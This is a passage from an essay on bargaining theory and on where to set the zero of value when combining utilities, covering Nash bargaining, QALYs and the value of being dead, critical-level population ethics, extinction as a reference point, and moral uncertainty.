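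Bob's threat works only if he can commit to it, because he would lose a point by carrying it out. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that people can often make such commitments. If Ann knows that Bob will back down, the default is still 3 each. The default therefore depends on what Bob can commit to as well as what he prefers.

### Prediction and fairness

In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used game theory to arbitrate between two musicians with a thin wall between them. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they want to practise at the same time. Matthew would rather they both played than that neither did, while Luke prefers the reverse. Failure to agree is therefore worse for Luke, and Braithwaite gives Matthew more than half of the evenings.

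John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". Matthew's tolerance of noise gives him a stronger bargaining position, but that doesn't seem to be a reason he deserves more evenings. Rawls thought a bargain can be fair only if it starts from a morally acceptable position. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen made a similar point about unemployed workers who accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. Bargaining theory may explain why the workers accept these wages, but the explanation doesn't make the wages fair.

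Giving both parties the same default doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a worker and an employer divide £100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The employer's utility rises in proportion to money, while the worker's rises with its square root, because the first few pounds matter most to the worker. The Nash solution gives the worker £33 and the employer £67. The worker gets less because someone who needs the money is more afraid of a gamble that might end in nothing.

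Defenders of the theory can reply to Rawls and Sen that it is meant to predict what rational people will agree to, and that a prediction should include threats if people can make them. Binmore and colleagues write that the theory has only peripheral relevance to what agreement would be just or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. Nash's own paper is less clear, because it describes the solution both as what each person should expect to get and as a fair bargain.

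If we separate predicting a bargain from arbitrating one, the objection to using the theory for arbitration still holds, but the theory becomes much less relevant to combining value systems. Knowing that Luke would do badly if talks failed helps us predict what he will accept, but it doesn't show that an impartial arbitrator should measure his gains from that outcome.

Some philosophers think that bargaining power matters morally. If morality is supposed to benefit everyone who takes part, a powerful party needs a reason to join, and a settlement that ignored what that party could get alone might not give it one. This is a good argument for making sure that nobody does worse than they would without an agreement, but a weaker one for dividing the remaining gains according to who can make the worst threats.

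Other philosophers keep the bargaining model but change the default. Fisher and McClennen argue that the bargaining model behind Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, cannot rest on threat advantage. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* proposes that the parties choose disagreement points as rights, which would equalise their bargaining power. This answers Rawls, but we then need a moral theory of what rights people have, and the default is no longer simply what would happen if talks failed.

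### Armstrong's mutual worth solution

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted a rule that takes power into account. In *Gains from trade* (Armstrong, 2013), he imagines a galactic republic negotiating with a slug that owns one leaf. If we score each party's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1 and add the scores, a large part of the galaxy's production could go to the slug. Armstrong thinks the republic would never accept this.

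His "mutual worth" solution scales each party's utility so that the default is 0 and what the party would get if it controlled all of the other party's decisions is 1. It then picks the outcome with the highest sum. The republic can gain at most a leaf, so a leaf's worth of utility counts as 1 on its scale but almost nothing on the slug's, because the slug could gain a galaxy. The formula resembles Pivato's default-to-best sum, but it can choose outcomes that leave someone worse off than the default, such as (1/2, −1/4).

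Armstrong defends these losses with an argument like Pivato's about a long series of encounters. If a party is equally likely to face a situation or its mirror image, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it the same amount, *h*, in both. Armstrong's solution gives it *x* in one and *y* in the other, where *x* + *y* is at least 2*h*, so the party does at least as well on average.

But this average treats a point as equally valuable in each encounter. To the republic, a point is worth a leaf when it meets the slug, and might be worth a thousand planets when it meets another republic. Gaining a point in the first encounter therefore doesn't make up for losing one in the second.

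In the comments, Wei Dai and other readers constructed cases in which the solution gives strange results:

- **Diminishing returns:** Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally, but Bob cares little about having more than one. His largest possible gain is therefore small, so the rule multiplies his utilities by 10 and gives him 1.9 of the 2 units.
- **Small differences in wealth:** Alice has $1,100 and Carol has $1,000, and both value every dollar equally. Alice can gain slightly less than Carol, so each of her dollars counts for slightly more, and she gets everything.
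- **Refusing a mutual gain:** someone offers Alice $50 and Carol $250 before they bargain. If Alice accepts, Carol becomes the richer one and takes everything, so Alice refuses an offer that would have made both of them richer.

Armstrong replied that any rule that maximises a sum tends to pick an extreme when the outcomes lie on a straight line, and that this would be rare with more realistic preferences. He also said one could restrict the rule to outcomes nobody finds worse than the default. This would stop Alice from taking Carol's money, but it would give up the feature he defended with the argument about repeated encounters. Another reader pointed out that if everyone had to use this rule, people could profit by changing their own preferences, or by seeking out partners whom the rule would force to give them resources.

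### Lying about the distance from failure

All the solutions so far assume that we know how much each party gains over the default. Two parties can agree about what would happen if talks failed and still lie about how bad it would be. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that such lies are a serious problem for the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and mutual worth solutions, even if someone outside the negotiation sets the default.

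Suppose total failure is the default for A and B, and B wants Z. If B falsely claims that X and Y would both be worse than total failure, Z is the only agreement left. A still gains 3 points from Z and may think this is a reasonable deal. If A and B can use lotteries, B has to exaggerate more. With Z at 10, B must claim that X is at least 13⅓ points below total failure, or the Nash solution will include some chance of X.

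The other two rules use each party's largest possible gain, so the liar must also keep that figure unchanged, for example by claiming to value highly an option that the other party would never accept. With these adjustments, a party that knows everyone's preferences can obtain any single outcome that the rule would otherwise allow.

If A tells the same kind of lie to get X, A will claim that Y and Z are worse than failure, while B claims that X and Y are. No agreement then seems acceptable to both, so they get total failure, although both would have preferred any of the three agreements. Armstrong leaves open how much harm small lies do, and whether lying still benefits someone who knows little about the other party's preferences.

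### Parties who never negotiate

Treutlein applies bargaining theory to people who cannot talk to each other. If the universe is large enough, it may contain distant agents who reason as we do but have different values. Our decision to take their values into account would then be evidence that they do the same for ours, and everyone might benefit. Treutlein asks what compromise such agents should pursue.

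One suggestion is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale and maximise the sum. Treutlein agrees that all the agents must maximise the same weighted sum, at least when the limits of what each can achieve form smooth curves. If two agents use different weights, one of them is giving up benefits that the other could provide with less sacrifice. But Treutlein objects to choosing the weights by normalising utilities, because this can leave someone worse off than they would be without a compromise.

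Suppose two agents each have two possible actions. If each just pursues its own values, the outcome is (0, 0). The other three outcomes are (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Both agents' utilities have the same variance over the four outcomes, so normalising by variance gives them the same unit. The sum is then highest at (−1, 3), but the first agent would do better to refuse and get 0. Treutlein therefore proposes choosing an acceptable agreement first and working out the weights from it. This makes sense for agents who can refuse a compromise, but whether a moral theory can refuse one is a separate question.

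Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the most promising choice, partly because agents who cannot communicate need a rule that others are likely to find independently. A solution that follows from a few plausible conditions may be such a rule. Treutlein also argues that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats agents with shared goals badly. Suppose three agents divide a surplus of 1, and the first two have the same utility function. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to their shared goal and half to the third agent's. The Nash solution gives the shared goal two thirds, because the shared gain appears twice in the Nash product.

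Choosing a default is much harder when there are no talks that could break down. The obvious candidate is that each agent pursues only its own values. Treutlein shows that this default can fail when there are more than two agents. In one example, three agents acting separately get 5, 5 and 15. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each, but the third gets only 5. The third agent won't accept less than 15 if that is its default, and the first two won't accept less than 8 each, so no compromise satisfies all three.

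The third agent's default of 15 depends on the other two not cooperating with each other, though they have no reason not to. Treutlein suggests instead using the best an agent could get if the others made the efficient compromise among themselves that was worst for that agent. In this example, that lowers the third agent's default from 15 to 5. This rules out pure threats, but the default is now a worst case and no longer a prediction of what the others would do.

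Ray and Vohra (2024) require the agreement to give each smaller group at least what it could get on its own, but they don't subtract this amount when calculating gains. Their approach resembles the treatment of outside offers in bargaining between two people. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, does without a given default. He extends Nash's conditions so that they select the agreement and the reference point together. This gives an answer when nobody knows what would happen if bargaining failed, but the reference point then comes from the conditions and not from any fact about failure.

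### Agreeing on the default but not on the rule

Even parties who agree on what counts as failure may use different rules to divide the gains. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with AI agents that different developers might train separately. In one of its games, two players each choose between two options. If both choose the first, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get 0.

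Maximising the sum of utilities leads to the first option, and favouring the worse-off player leads to the second. Maximising the Nash product leads to a coin toss between the two, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. Each rule has some merit, and all three measure gains from the same zero. But if one player maximises the sum and the other favours the worse-off player, they choose different options and both get nothing.

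Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. When a game had a single obvious way to cooperate, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, agents did slightly worse with a new partner that followed the same rule than with the partner they had trained with, and much worse with a new partner that followed a different rule. In a more complex game, where players collected coins on a grid, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to follow a fairer rule for cheating and punished it.

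Stastny and colleagues then gave the agents several acceptable rules and let them switch when a partner seemed to be following a different one. Coordination failed only when two agents had no rule in common. But if one agent accepts either of two rules and its partner accepts only one, they end up using the partner's rule. An agent can therefore gain by refusing to compromise about fairness, unless its partner refuses as well.

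## Can death, non-existence or extinction be everyone's zero?

Death seems a better shared zero than the failure of talks, since it can happen to anyone and nobody has to commit to it in advance. Health economists have assigned a value of zero to being dead since the 1970s, so we can see how well this works. Philosophers who compare populations of different sizes need a related zero, the level of wellbeing at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. For moral theories, the obvious counterpart is human extinction.

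### Measuring health in years of life

Health services have to compare treatments that extend life with treatments that only make it better. They often measure the benefits of both in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in worse health usually counts as a fraction, and being dead counts as 0. To find the fractions, researchers ask members of the public about imaginary states of health. Many describe these states using the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression.

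The usual method is the time trade-off. Suppose Ann can have ten years with moderate pain or a shorter time in full health, either followed by death. If six healthy years seem as good to her as ten painful ones, then 10 × *u*(pain) = 6 × 1, and a year with moderate pain is worth 0.6. This works like the lotteries that measured how much Ann liked Bangkok, but varies length of life instead of probability. It assumes that twice as long in the same state is worth twice as much.

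Some people would rather have no time at all than ten years in a very bad state, so they rate the state worse than dead. Researchers then add ten healthy years to the start of the bad option, so that people have healthy years to give up. If Bob finds ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones exactly as good as seven healthy years, then 10 + 10*u* = 7, and the bad state is worth −0.3. The lowest value he can give is −1, where he gives up all ten healthy years.

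An older version of the task allowed much lower numbers. It asked people to compare immediate death with ten years of life, healthy at first and then in a bad state. Someone who needed 117 healthy months to make up for three bad ones gave the bad state a value of −117/3, or −39. Taken literally, this implies that sparing one person a year in the bad state is worth as much as giving another person 39 more years of full health. The scale stops at full health but has no lower limit. *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) describes how researchers dealt with such answers, and calls their judgements arbitrary and contradictory. One group compressed all the negative values so that the lowest became −1, and a later study for England treated −1 as meaning "−1 or lower".

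### How attachment to life changes the unit

The time trade-off uses two anchors, being dead and a year of full health. It counts the step between them equally for each person, so it compares units of utility between people.

Schneider and van Hout (2019) object to this in *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities*. People mostly agree about which health problems are worse, but they differ greatly in how much life they would give up to avoid them. Some won't give up any. They may care a lot about pain and still want every year they can have with their children. On a scale from dead to full health, their strong attachment to life makes every health problem look small.

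In Schneider and van Hout's example, two people rate three states. The first thinks pain is worse than immobility, and the second thinks the reverse.

| | Immobile | In pain | Both | Range from full health to worst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Second person | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.35 | |
| Average with equal ranges | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.35 | |

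Within their own ranges, the two people have equally strong and opposite opinions. But the second person's range is more than three times as wide, so immobility is worse on average. Someone who refused to give up any time would rate every state at 1 and have no influence on the order. The last row shows the result of giving both people the same range when comparing the health states with each other, then converting the results back to the scale from dead to full health. With this method, the two opinions cancel out.

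A similar problem affects comparisons between illness and death. Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, imagines two friends, Rachel and Ross. For Rachel, the drop from full health to the worst health state is twice as large as the drop to being dead, while for Ross it is half as large. If full health is 1 and being dead is 0, Rachel's value for the worst state is −1 and Ross's is 0.5. Their opinions mirror each other, yet the average is −0.25, which places the worst state below being dead, as Rachel does.

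Jakubczyk instead applies the zero-one rule with being dead as one of the outcomes, so everyone has the same distance between full health and the outcome they consider worst. When Rachel's and Ross's values are combined, the worst state and being dead are then equal. In data from 1,252 people in Poland, 63% of whom rated the worst state below dead, this method raised the worst state's average value from about −0.42 to −0.25. With a statistical model that allowed for answers below −1, the rise was larger, from −0.45 to −0.11. Jakubczyk expects the method to give life-extending treatments a higher priority, because it makes years in poor health count for more and improvements in health count for less.

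Schneider and van Hout's remedy has a defect that Jakubczyk's lacks, which is that a group can rank an illness below being dead when none of its members do. Suppose Alice and Bob both rate a moderate illness at 0.1, slightly better than dead. Alice rates the worst state at 0.05 and Bob rates it at −1. If we average their opinions about illness separately from their opinions about survival, the moderate illness gets about −0.03, which is worse than dead.

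A strong attachment to life seems irrelevant to how much influence someone should have when we ask whether pain is worse than immobility, but it is part of the answer when we ask how much health is worth a year of life. We still can't tell from either set of interviews whether Rachel and Ross have the same amount at stake. Jakubczyk treats their greatest fears as equal in size, which is another unit comparison, and defends this as a fair way to give people equal influence.

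### Must dead be zero?

The researchers who introduced the time trade-off in 1972 wrote that they had set the value of being dead at zero arbitrarily, for convenience. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2018) argued in *Setting Dead at Zero* that there is a better reason. QALYs multiply the value of a state by its duration. According to a summary by Radboudumc (2018), the Dutch medical centre that announced their findings, there should therefore be some state whose duration doesn't matter to people, and only being dead could be that state. If a year of being dead were worth 0.1, a longer time dead would be better than a shorter one.

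Schneider (2020) replies to this and related arguments in *Setting Dead at Zero?*. In one of these arguments, Roudijk and colleagues suppose that Alice is indifferent between two lives. The first has ten years in full health and ten at 0.7, and the second has fifteen in full health and five at 0.4, so each is worth 17 QALYs. Roudijk and colleagues add 2 to every duration and get 20.4 and 19.8. They conclude that moving the zero changes Alice's preferences, and that the scale must therefore have a fixed zero. But the first life also contains zero years at 0.4, and the second contains zero years at 0.7. Schneider adds 2 to these durations as well, and both lives come to 21.2.

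We can run the same test on the values of the health states. If full health is 1 and being dead is 0, ten years at 0.6 are worth 6, and so are six years in full health followed by four years dead. If we add 0.5 to every value, including the value of being dead, both totals rise to 11 (10 × 1.1 and 6 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5). If we add 0.5 only to the living states and leave being dead at 0, the totals are 11 and 9. So we can give being dead any number, as long as we shift the other states by the same amount.

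Another argument starts from the idea that people are indifferent between all states of health that last no time, which Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues call the zero-condition in *The Zero-Condition*. Roudijk and colleagues extend this to say that spending no time in a state of health is as good as being dead for any length of time, which requires being dead to have a value of zero. Schneider objects that these are not two separate options, because anyone who is dead is also spending no time in any state of health, so nobody could reveal a preference by choosing between them.

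A textbook argument for setting death at zero is that people stay dead forever, so any other value would add up to infinity. Schneider answers that analysts usually give less weight to later years, which keeps the sum finite, and that the endless years of death appear in every option and cancel. They cancel only once everyone would be dead under either option. Before that, the benefit of a life-extending treatment is the difference in value between a year alive and a year dead.

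Schneider also considers the claim that the dead experience nothing, so zero is the only possible value. The claim relies on utility being a quantity of experience, but the interviews measure preferences. People also hold different beliefs about death. One participant in a valuation study, asked to rate being dead from 0 to 100, said it could be 100 in heaven or 0 in hell.

Sampson and colleagues want to remove being dead from the interviews. People's answers about it vary with their attitudes to euthanasia, and some refuse to answer. In one study, over 40% of respondents didn't realise that the time trade-off would shorten their lives. Sampson and colleagues suggest alternatives for the bottom of the scale, including the worst state the questionnaire can describe, unconsciousness and, for short illnesses, sleep. They say researchers could still compare treatments without difficulty, because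 someone who is dead produces no QALYs whichever state is chosen. In a 2024 version of their paper, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Why are QALYs 0 when you are dead?* (2024), they call the idea of a value for being dead "meaningless".

This answer relies on a substantial unstated assumption. Suppose the public would rate an illness at 0.4 and the worst state at −0.5 on the usual scale. We can instead set the worst state to 0 and keep full health at 1.

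| | Dead as zero | Worst health state as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1 | 1 |
| Illness | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dead | 0 | 0.33 |
| Worst health state | −0.5 | 0 |

On the usual scale, an extra year with the illness is worth 0.4, and curing the illness for a year is worth 0.6. If we use the second scale but say that the dead produce no QALYs, the extra year is worth 0.6 and the cure 0.4. The priorities swap because we have moved being dead from 0.33 to 0, level with the worst state. To keep the original priorities, we would have to subtract 0.33 for each year someone would otherwise have been dead, and we can only find that figure by making a comparison with death. Jakubczyk makes the related argument, against Sampson and colleagues, that we have to measure the benefits of most treatments relative to death because they are meant to postpone it.

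More recent work suggests that the trouble lies partly in the question people are asked. *Immediate Death* (Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues, including Roudijk, 2025) analysed choices by 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago. It set zero at a life of no duration and estimated the value of "immediate death" on that scale. The estimate was −2.1 if every future year counts equally and −0.28 if later years count for less, an assumption that fitted the choices better. People apparently treat dying now as worse than having no more time. Setting immediate death to zero instead would have raised the value of the worst health state from −0.54 to about −0.2. The researchers recommend fixing the zero through choices about length of life, without asking about immediate death. This keeps the zero that Roudijk and colleagues defended in 2018 but finds it in a different way.

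Describing a patient in palliative care can also change the values people give to health states. *Does context matter?* reports a survey that asked more than 5,000 people in Australia, Ireland and the UK to choose between two health states and immediate death. The patient's life expectancy had a larger effect on the values than the support available.

Some valuation methods now treat death separately. In *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, people first rated the parts of the questionnaire against each other and later placed being dead on the scale. The ICECAP questionnaires, which measure what people are able to do and be, use their own worst state as zero. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* acknowledges that this leaves it unclear where being dead falls on the scale.

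The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, still uses a scale on which 0 means dead. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports new values from 1,200 time trade-off interviews, which replace British values from the 1990s. The worst state is now worth −0.567, close to the old figure of −0.594 (ISPOR, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*). Values between the worst state and full health rose and moved closer together, so extra years of life count for more and improvements in health often count for less (OHE, *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*).

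To test the effect of the new values, researchers recalculated 39 past decisions. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports that the cost of gaining one QALY fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. It rose by a median of 59% for non-cancer medicines that don't extend life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values (Lamb, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, 2026). The new values come from new interviews and a more detailed questionnaire, but being dead is still the zero and full health is still the upper anchor. The results show how much the funding of medicines depends on where illnesses lie between those two points.

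### The neutral level of a life

Death ends an existing life. Whether it is good to create a new life is a different question, and it needs a different zero. We can't find this zero by asking how well off someone would be if they had never existed. Broome argues that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been worse for that person, but there would have been nobody for it to be worse for.

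Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) therefore defines the neutral level by the effect on the world instead of on the person. It is the wellbeing at which adding someone makes the world neither better nor worse, if nobody else is affected. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson call this the critical level in *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics* (2005). They distinguish it from the wellbeing of a life that is neutral for the person who lives it. They set that wellbeing at zero and identify such a life with one without any experiences.

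If *c* is the critical level, their rule adds up each person's distance above it:

Value of a population = (*u*₁ − *c*) + (*u*₂ − *c*) + … + (*u*ₙ − *c*)

Suppose two people have a wellbeing of 5 each, and we can add a third at 2:

If *c* = 0, adding the person raises the value from 5 + 5 = 10 to 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, so adding them is good.

If *c* = 3, adding the person lowers the value from 2 + 2 = 4 to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so adding them is bad.

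Nobody's life has changed between the two lines. If the same people exist whatever we do, *c* cancels like any other offset.

The dispute over *c* is about which unwelcome result to accept. If *c* is zero, the rule is ordinary total utilitarianism. Ten people at 10 are then worth 100, and 1,001 people at 0.1 are worth 100.1, although their lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Raising *c* to 3 avoids it, because each life at 0.1 then counts as −2.9. But each life at 2 counts as −1, even though it is good for the person who lives it. The rule therefore ranks adding one person who suffers terribly, at −10, above adding fourteen people at 2, because adding the one lowers the total value by 13 and adding the fourteen lowers it by 14.

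Many people think that creating someone with an ordinary life is neither good nor bad, whether the life is fairly good or very good. Broome shows that these additions can't all be exactly as good as adding nobody. If adding someone at wellbeing level 2 is as good as adding nobody, and so is adding them at level 5, the two additions must be equally good. But it is better to add the person at 5. So at most one level can be neutral in this sense. One could say instead that, for a range of levels, adding someone is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as adding nobody. This preserves some of the intuition, but it doesn't give us a single level to use as zero.

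Two moral theories can therefore assign the same well-being to every life but differ on whose existence makes the world better. Giving both theories the same critical level would settle that moral question.

### Saving lives or improving them

The neutral level also affects decisions about charity. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that evaluates charities, measures benefits with surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. One extra point for one person for one year is one WELLBY. A score of 0 means complete dissatisfaction, not being dead, so someone has to decide which score is neutral.

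We can measure the benefit of a charity that improves lives without choosing a neutral point. For example, therapy that raises someone's satisfaction from 3 to 4 for two years produces two WELLBYs regardless. But the benefit of a charity that saves lives depends on the neutral point, because each extra year is worth the person's satisfaction minus that point. Suppose a donation could either save a child who would live another 60 years at a satisfaction of 4.5, or pay for therapy that produces 120 WELLBYs.

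| Neutral point | Saving the child | Therapy | Better use of the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 120 | Saving the child |
| 2 | 150 | 120 | Saving the child |
| 4 | 30 | 120 | Therapy |
| 5 | −30 | 120 | Therapy |

In *The Elephant in the Bednet* (2022), the Institute made such a comparison between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, and StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression. It considered neutral points from 0 to 5 and several views about how bad death is at different ages. The Against Malaria Foundation was 1.3 times as cost-effective as StrongMinds under the assumptions most favourable to bednets, and StrongMinds was 12 times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation under the least favourable. The neutral point accounts for only part of this difference, because the views about death varied too. The Institute has since lowered its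 estimate for StrongMinds, so the ratios are out of date, but any new estimate for bednets will depend on the neutral point in the same way.

In a small British study by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues, published in 2018, participants on average thought a life at about 2 out of 10 was as bad as being dead. A neutral point of 5 would imply that the child in the table is better off dying, which is hard to accept if most people at 4.5 want to go on living. That is a good reason to reject 5 for decisions about saving lives. It is weaker evidence on whether creating a new life at 4.5 would be good, because people can want to go on living without thinking that the world needs more lives like theirs.

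### Human extinction

A moral theory can't die, so a failure shared by all theories has to be an outcome they all evaluate. Theories differ on whether human extinction is bad, although it seems a natural choice for this outcome, especially if we think of it as the worst thing that could happen.

In a small imaginary world, ten people have lived, each with 6 points of happiness and 1 of suffering. If humanity survives, twenty more people will live, each with 5 points of happiness and 2 of suffering. Each of them will have a wellbeing of 3, compared with 5 for each of the first ten.

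| What the theory values | Extinction now | Survival | Survival if we set extinction to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 50 | 110 | +60 |
| Total wellbeing above a critical level of 4 | 10 | −10 | −20 |
| Average wellbeing | 5 | 3.67 | −1.33 |
| As little suffering as possible | −10 | −50 | −40 |

Only the theory that values total wellbeing ranks survival above extinction. If the twenty later people had a wellbeing of 7 each, the theories in the second and third rows would also rank survival higher, so their ranking depends on a forecast of later people's wellbeing. The last theory would still rank extinction higher if those lives contained any suffering, unless dying out caused more. Less extreme views give suffering extra weight but still count happiness, and they could favour either outcome. On another view, extinction is bad for the people whose lives it cuts short, but failing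 to create later generations is no loss.

We can still set extinction to zero for every theory, since each theory's offset is free. Other outcomes are then measured relative to extinction, and the theories disagree about which of them are better than it. Sharing this zero doesn't mean the theories agree that extinction is neutral, or that it is a failure.

This disagreement matters for the rules that need a default. Nakamura and Kaneko's theorem requires everyone to prefer every option to the origin, but three of the theories in the table rank survival below extinction. If survival and extinction are the only options, the default-to-best sum fails as well, because those three theories rank no option above extinction. "Extinction" also covers several outcomes, since humanity could die out painlessly or violently and leave behind a world with or without animals that suffer. A theory that gives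 weight to suffering may rank these outcomes very differently, so the parties would have to agree on a detailed description before using extinction as a reference.

Recent work on the value of the future often measures from extinction or something close to it. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill multiplies the chance that humanity survives this century by the value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best feasible future. "Surviving" here means avoiding any catastrophe that destroys nearly all the value of the future, including extinction. If the chance is 80% and the fraction is 10%, the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Keeping the chance of survival at 80% but making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72.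 MacAskill concludes that, on these figures, falling short of the best future is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving.

The multiplication works only if not surviving has a value of zero. The full calculation is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0, and the second term drops out. The figure of 36 doesn't depend on the choice of zero, because it is a ratio of two gains. It does depend on how much better than extinction the expected future is, compared with the best future, and moral theories disagree about that.

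Suppose a theory gives extinction 0 and the best future 1, but gives the average future with survivors −0.1 because of how much suffering is expected in it. Making the future as good as possible is then worth 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, even more than before. Making survival certain is worth 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, which is a loss. The two theories share a zero and a best outcome but differ on whether to prevent extinction. The scale doesn't work for a theory that ranks no possible future above extinction, because its best future can't be worth 1 if extinction is worth 0.

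## What can serve as the default when the parties are moral theories?

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is about how to act when we are uncertain about morality and not just about the facts. In its opening example, Alice has £20, which she could spend on dinner at a pleasant restaurant or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what each choice would do and still not know what she ought to do, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

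The book mainly defends a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Alice gives each moral theory a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely she thinks it is to be true. She then picks the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighted by these credences.

In a case from *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022), an option called Up is worth 5 according to theory A and 1 according to theory B, while Down is worth 4 according to both. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. Up then scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and Down scores 4. The table shows the effect of rescaling B.

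| | Up | Down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.4 | 4 | Down |
| Add 100 to all of B's figures | 43.4 | 44 | Down |
| Divide all of B's figures by 10 | 3.04 | 2.56 | Up |

Adding 100 raises both totals by 40, so it makes no difference. Setting extinction, or any other outcome, to zero for both theories would not help Alice decide either. She needs the rate of exchange between A's points and B's. If one of B's points counts for less than half of one of A's, she should choose Up, and otherwise Down.

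Gustafsson calls the need for such a rate the main drawback of an otherwise compelling rule, because moral theories typically don't include one. For example, total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the average. In a world of eight billion people, giving one person an extra point of wellbeing raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. If a point of total wellbeing counts the same as a point of average wellbeing, the average view barely affects most choices. Gustafsson thinks any other rate would be arbitrary and even less plausible.

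A default outcome could help Alice set the rate if she also had a second outcome as an anchor. Otherwise, the default can matter only if she replaces the average with a different rule. She could follow the theory in which she has the most credence, which doesn't require comparing value across theories. But she would then choose Up however much is at stake according to B. Her choice would also depend on how we count theories. If Alice has a credence of 0.3 in each of two versions of utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival, she follows the rival, although her total credence in utilitarianism is 0.6.

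### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and we do what they decide. He offered this as a metaphor that seemed to point in the right direction and left the parliament's rules open.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and make the bargaining precise. Each theory has one delegate, who wants whatever the theory ranks highest. The delegates choose the option or lottery *x* with the highest value of

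[*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*d*)]^*p*₁ × … × [*u*ₙ(*x*) − *u*ₙ(*d*)]^*p*ₙ

where *d* is the default and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the credences. This is the Nash product with each gain raised to the power of the credence in that theory. The delegates consider only options that no theory ranks below the default.

Like the ordinary Nash product, the formula needs no rate of exchange between theories. It also avoids the problem of counting theories, because two identical theories, each with a credence of 0.3, together contribute *g*^0.3 × *g*^0.3 = *g*^0.6, just as one theory with a credence of 0.6 would.

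The rule favours compromises that every theory ranks fairly high. Suppose three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to theories A and B, and the default is worth (0, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the delegates choose the middle option whenever the credence in A is between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone who followed only the theory they had most credence in would never choose that option, except perhaps to break a tie.

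### What would the theories get without an agreement?

Moral theories own nothing and can't act, so there doesn't seem to be a fact about what each would get if its delegate refused to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept this and treat the default as something to choose so that the rule gives satisfactory answers.

If Alice couldn't make up her mind, she might go to the restaurant out of habit. But making her habit the default would give a theory that approves of restaurant dinners a stronger bargaining position, even though her habit has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

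Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds of default:

- **Each theory's worst available result.** These results can come from different options, so the default need not be something anyone could do.
- **The random dictator point.** Imagine a lottery that picks one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and carries out that theory's favourite option. The default is what this lottery is worth to each theory on average.
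- **An independent reference point.** This could be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best apart from morality.

We can compare them using one of the paper's examples. Abdullah gives out grants and is unsure whether all sentient creatures have moral status or only humans do. He has four applications.

| Proposal | If all sentient creatures count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
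| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease, with harm to some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credence is equally divided and making no grant is worth 0 according to both theories. The Nash product then gives these results:

| Default | Value of the default | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst result among all four proposals | −50, 0 | Cash |
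| Worst result, leaving out the rat research | 10, 0 | Disease eradication |
| Random dictator point | 15, 5 | 78% chance of disease eradication, 22% chance of leaflets |
| No grant | 0, 0 | Disease eradication |

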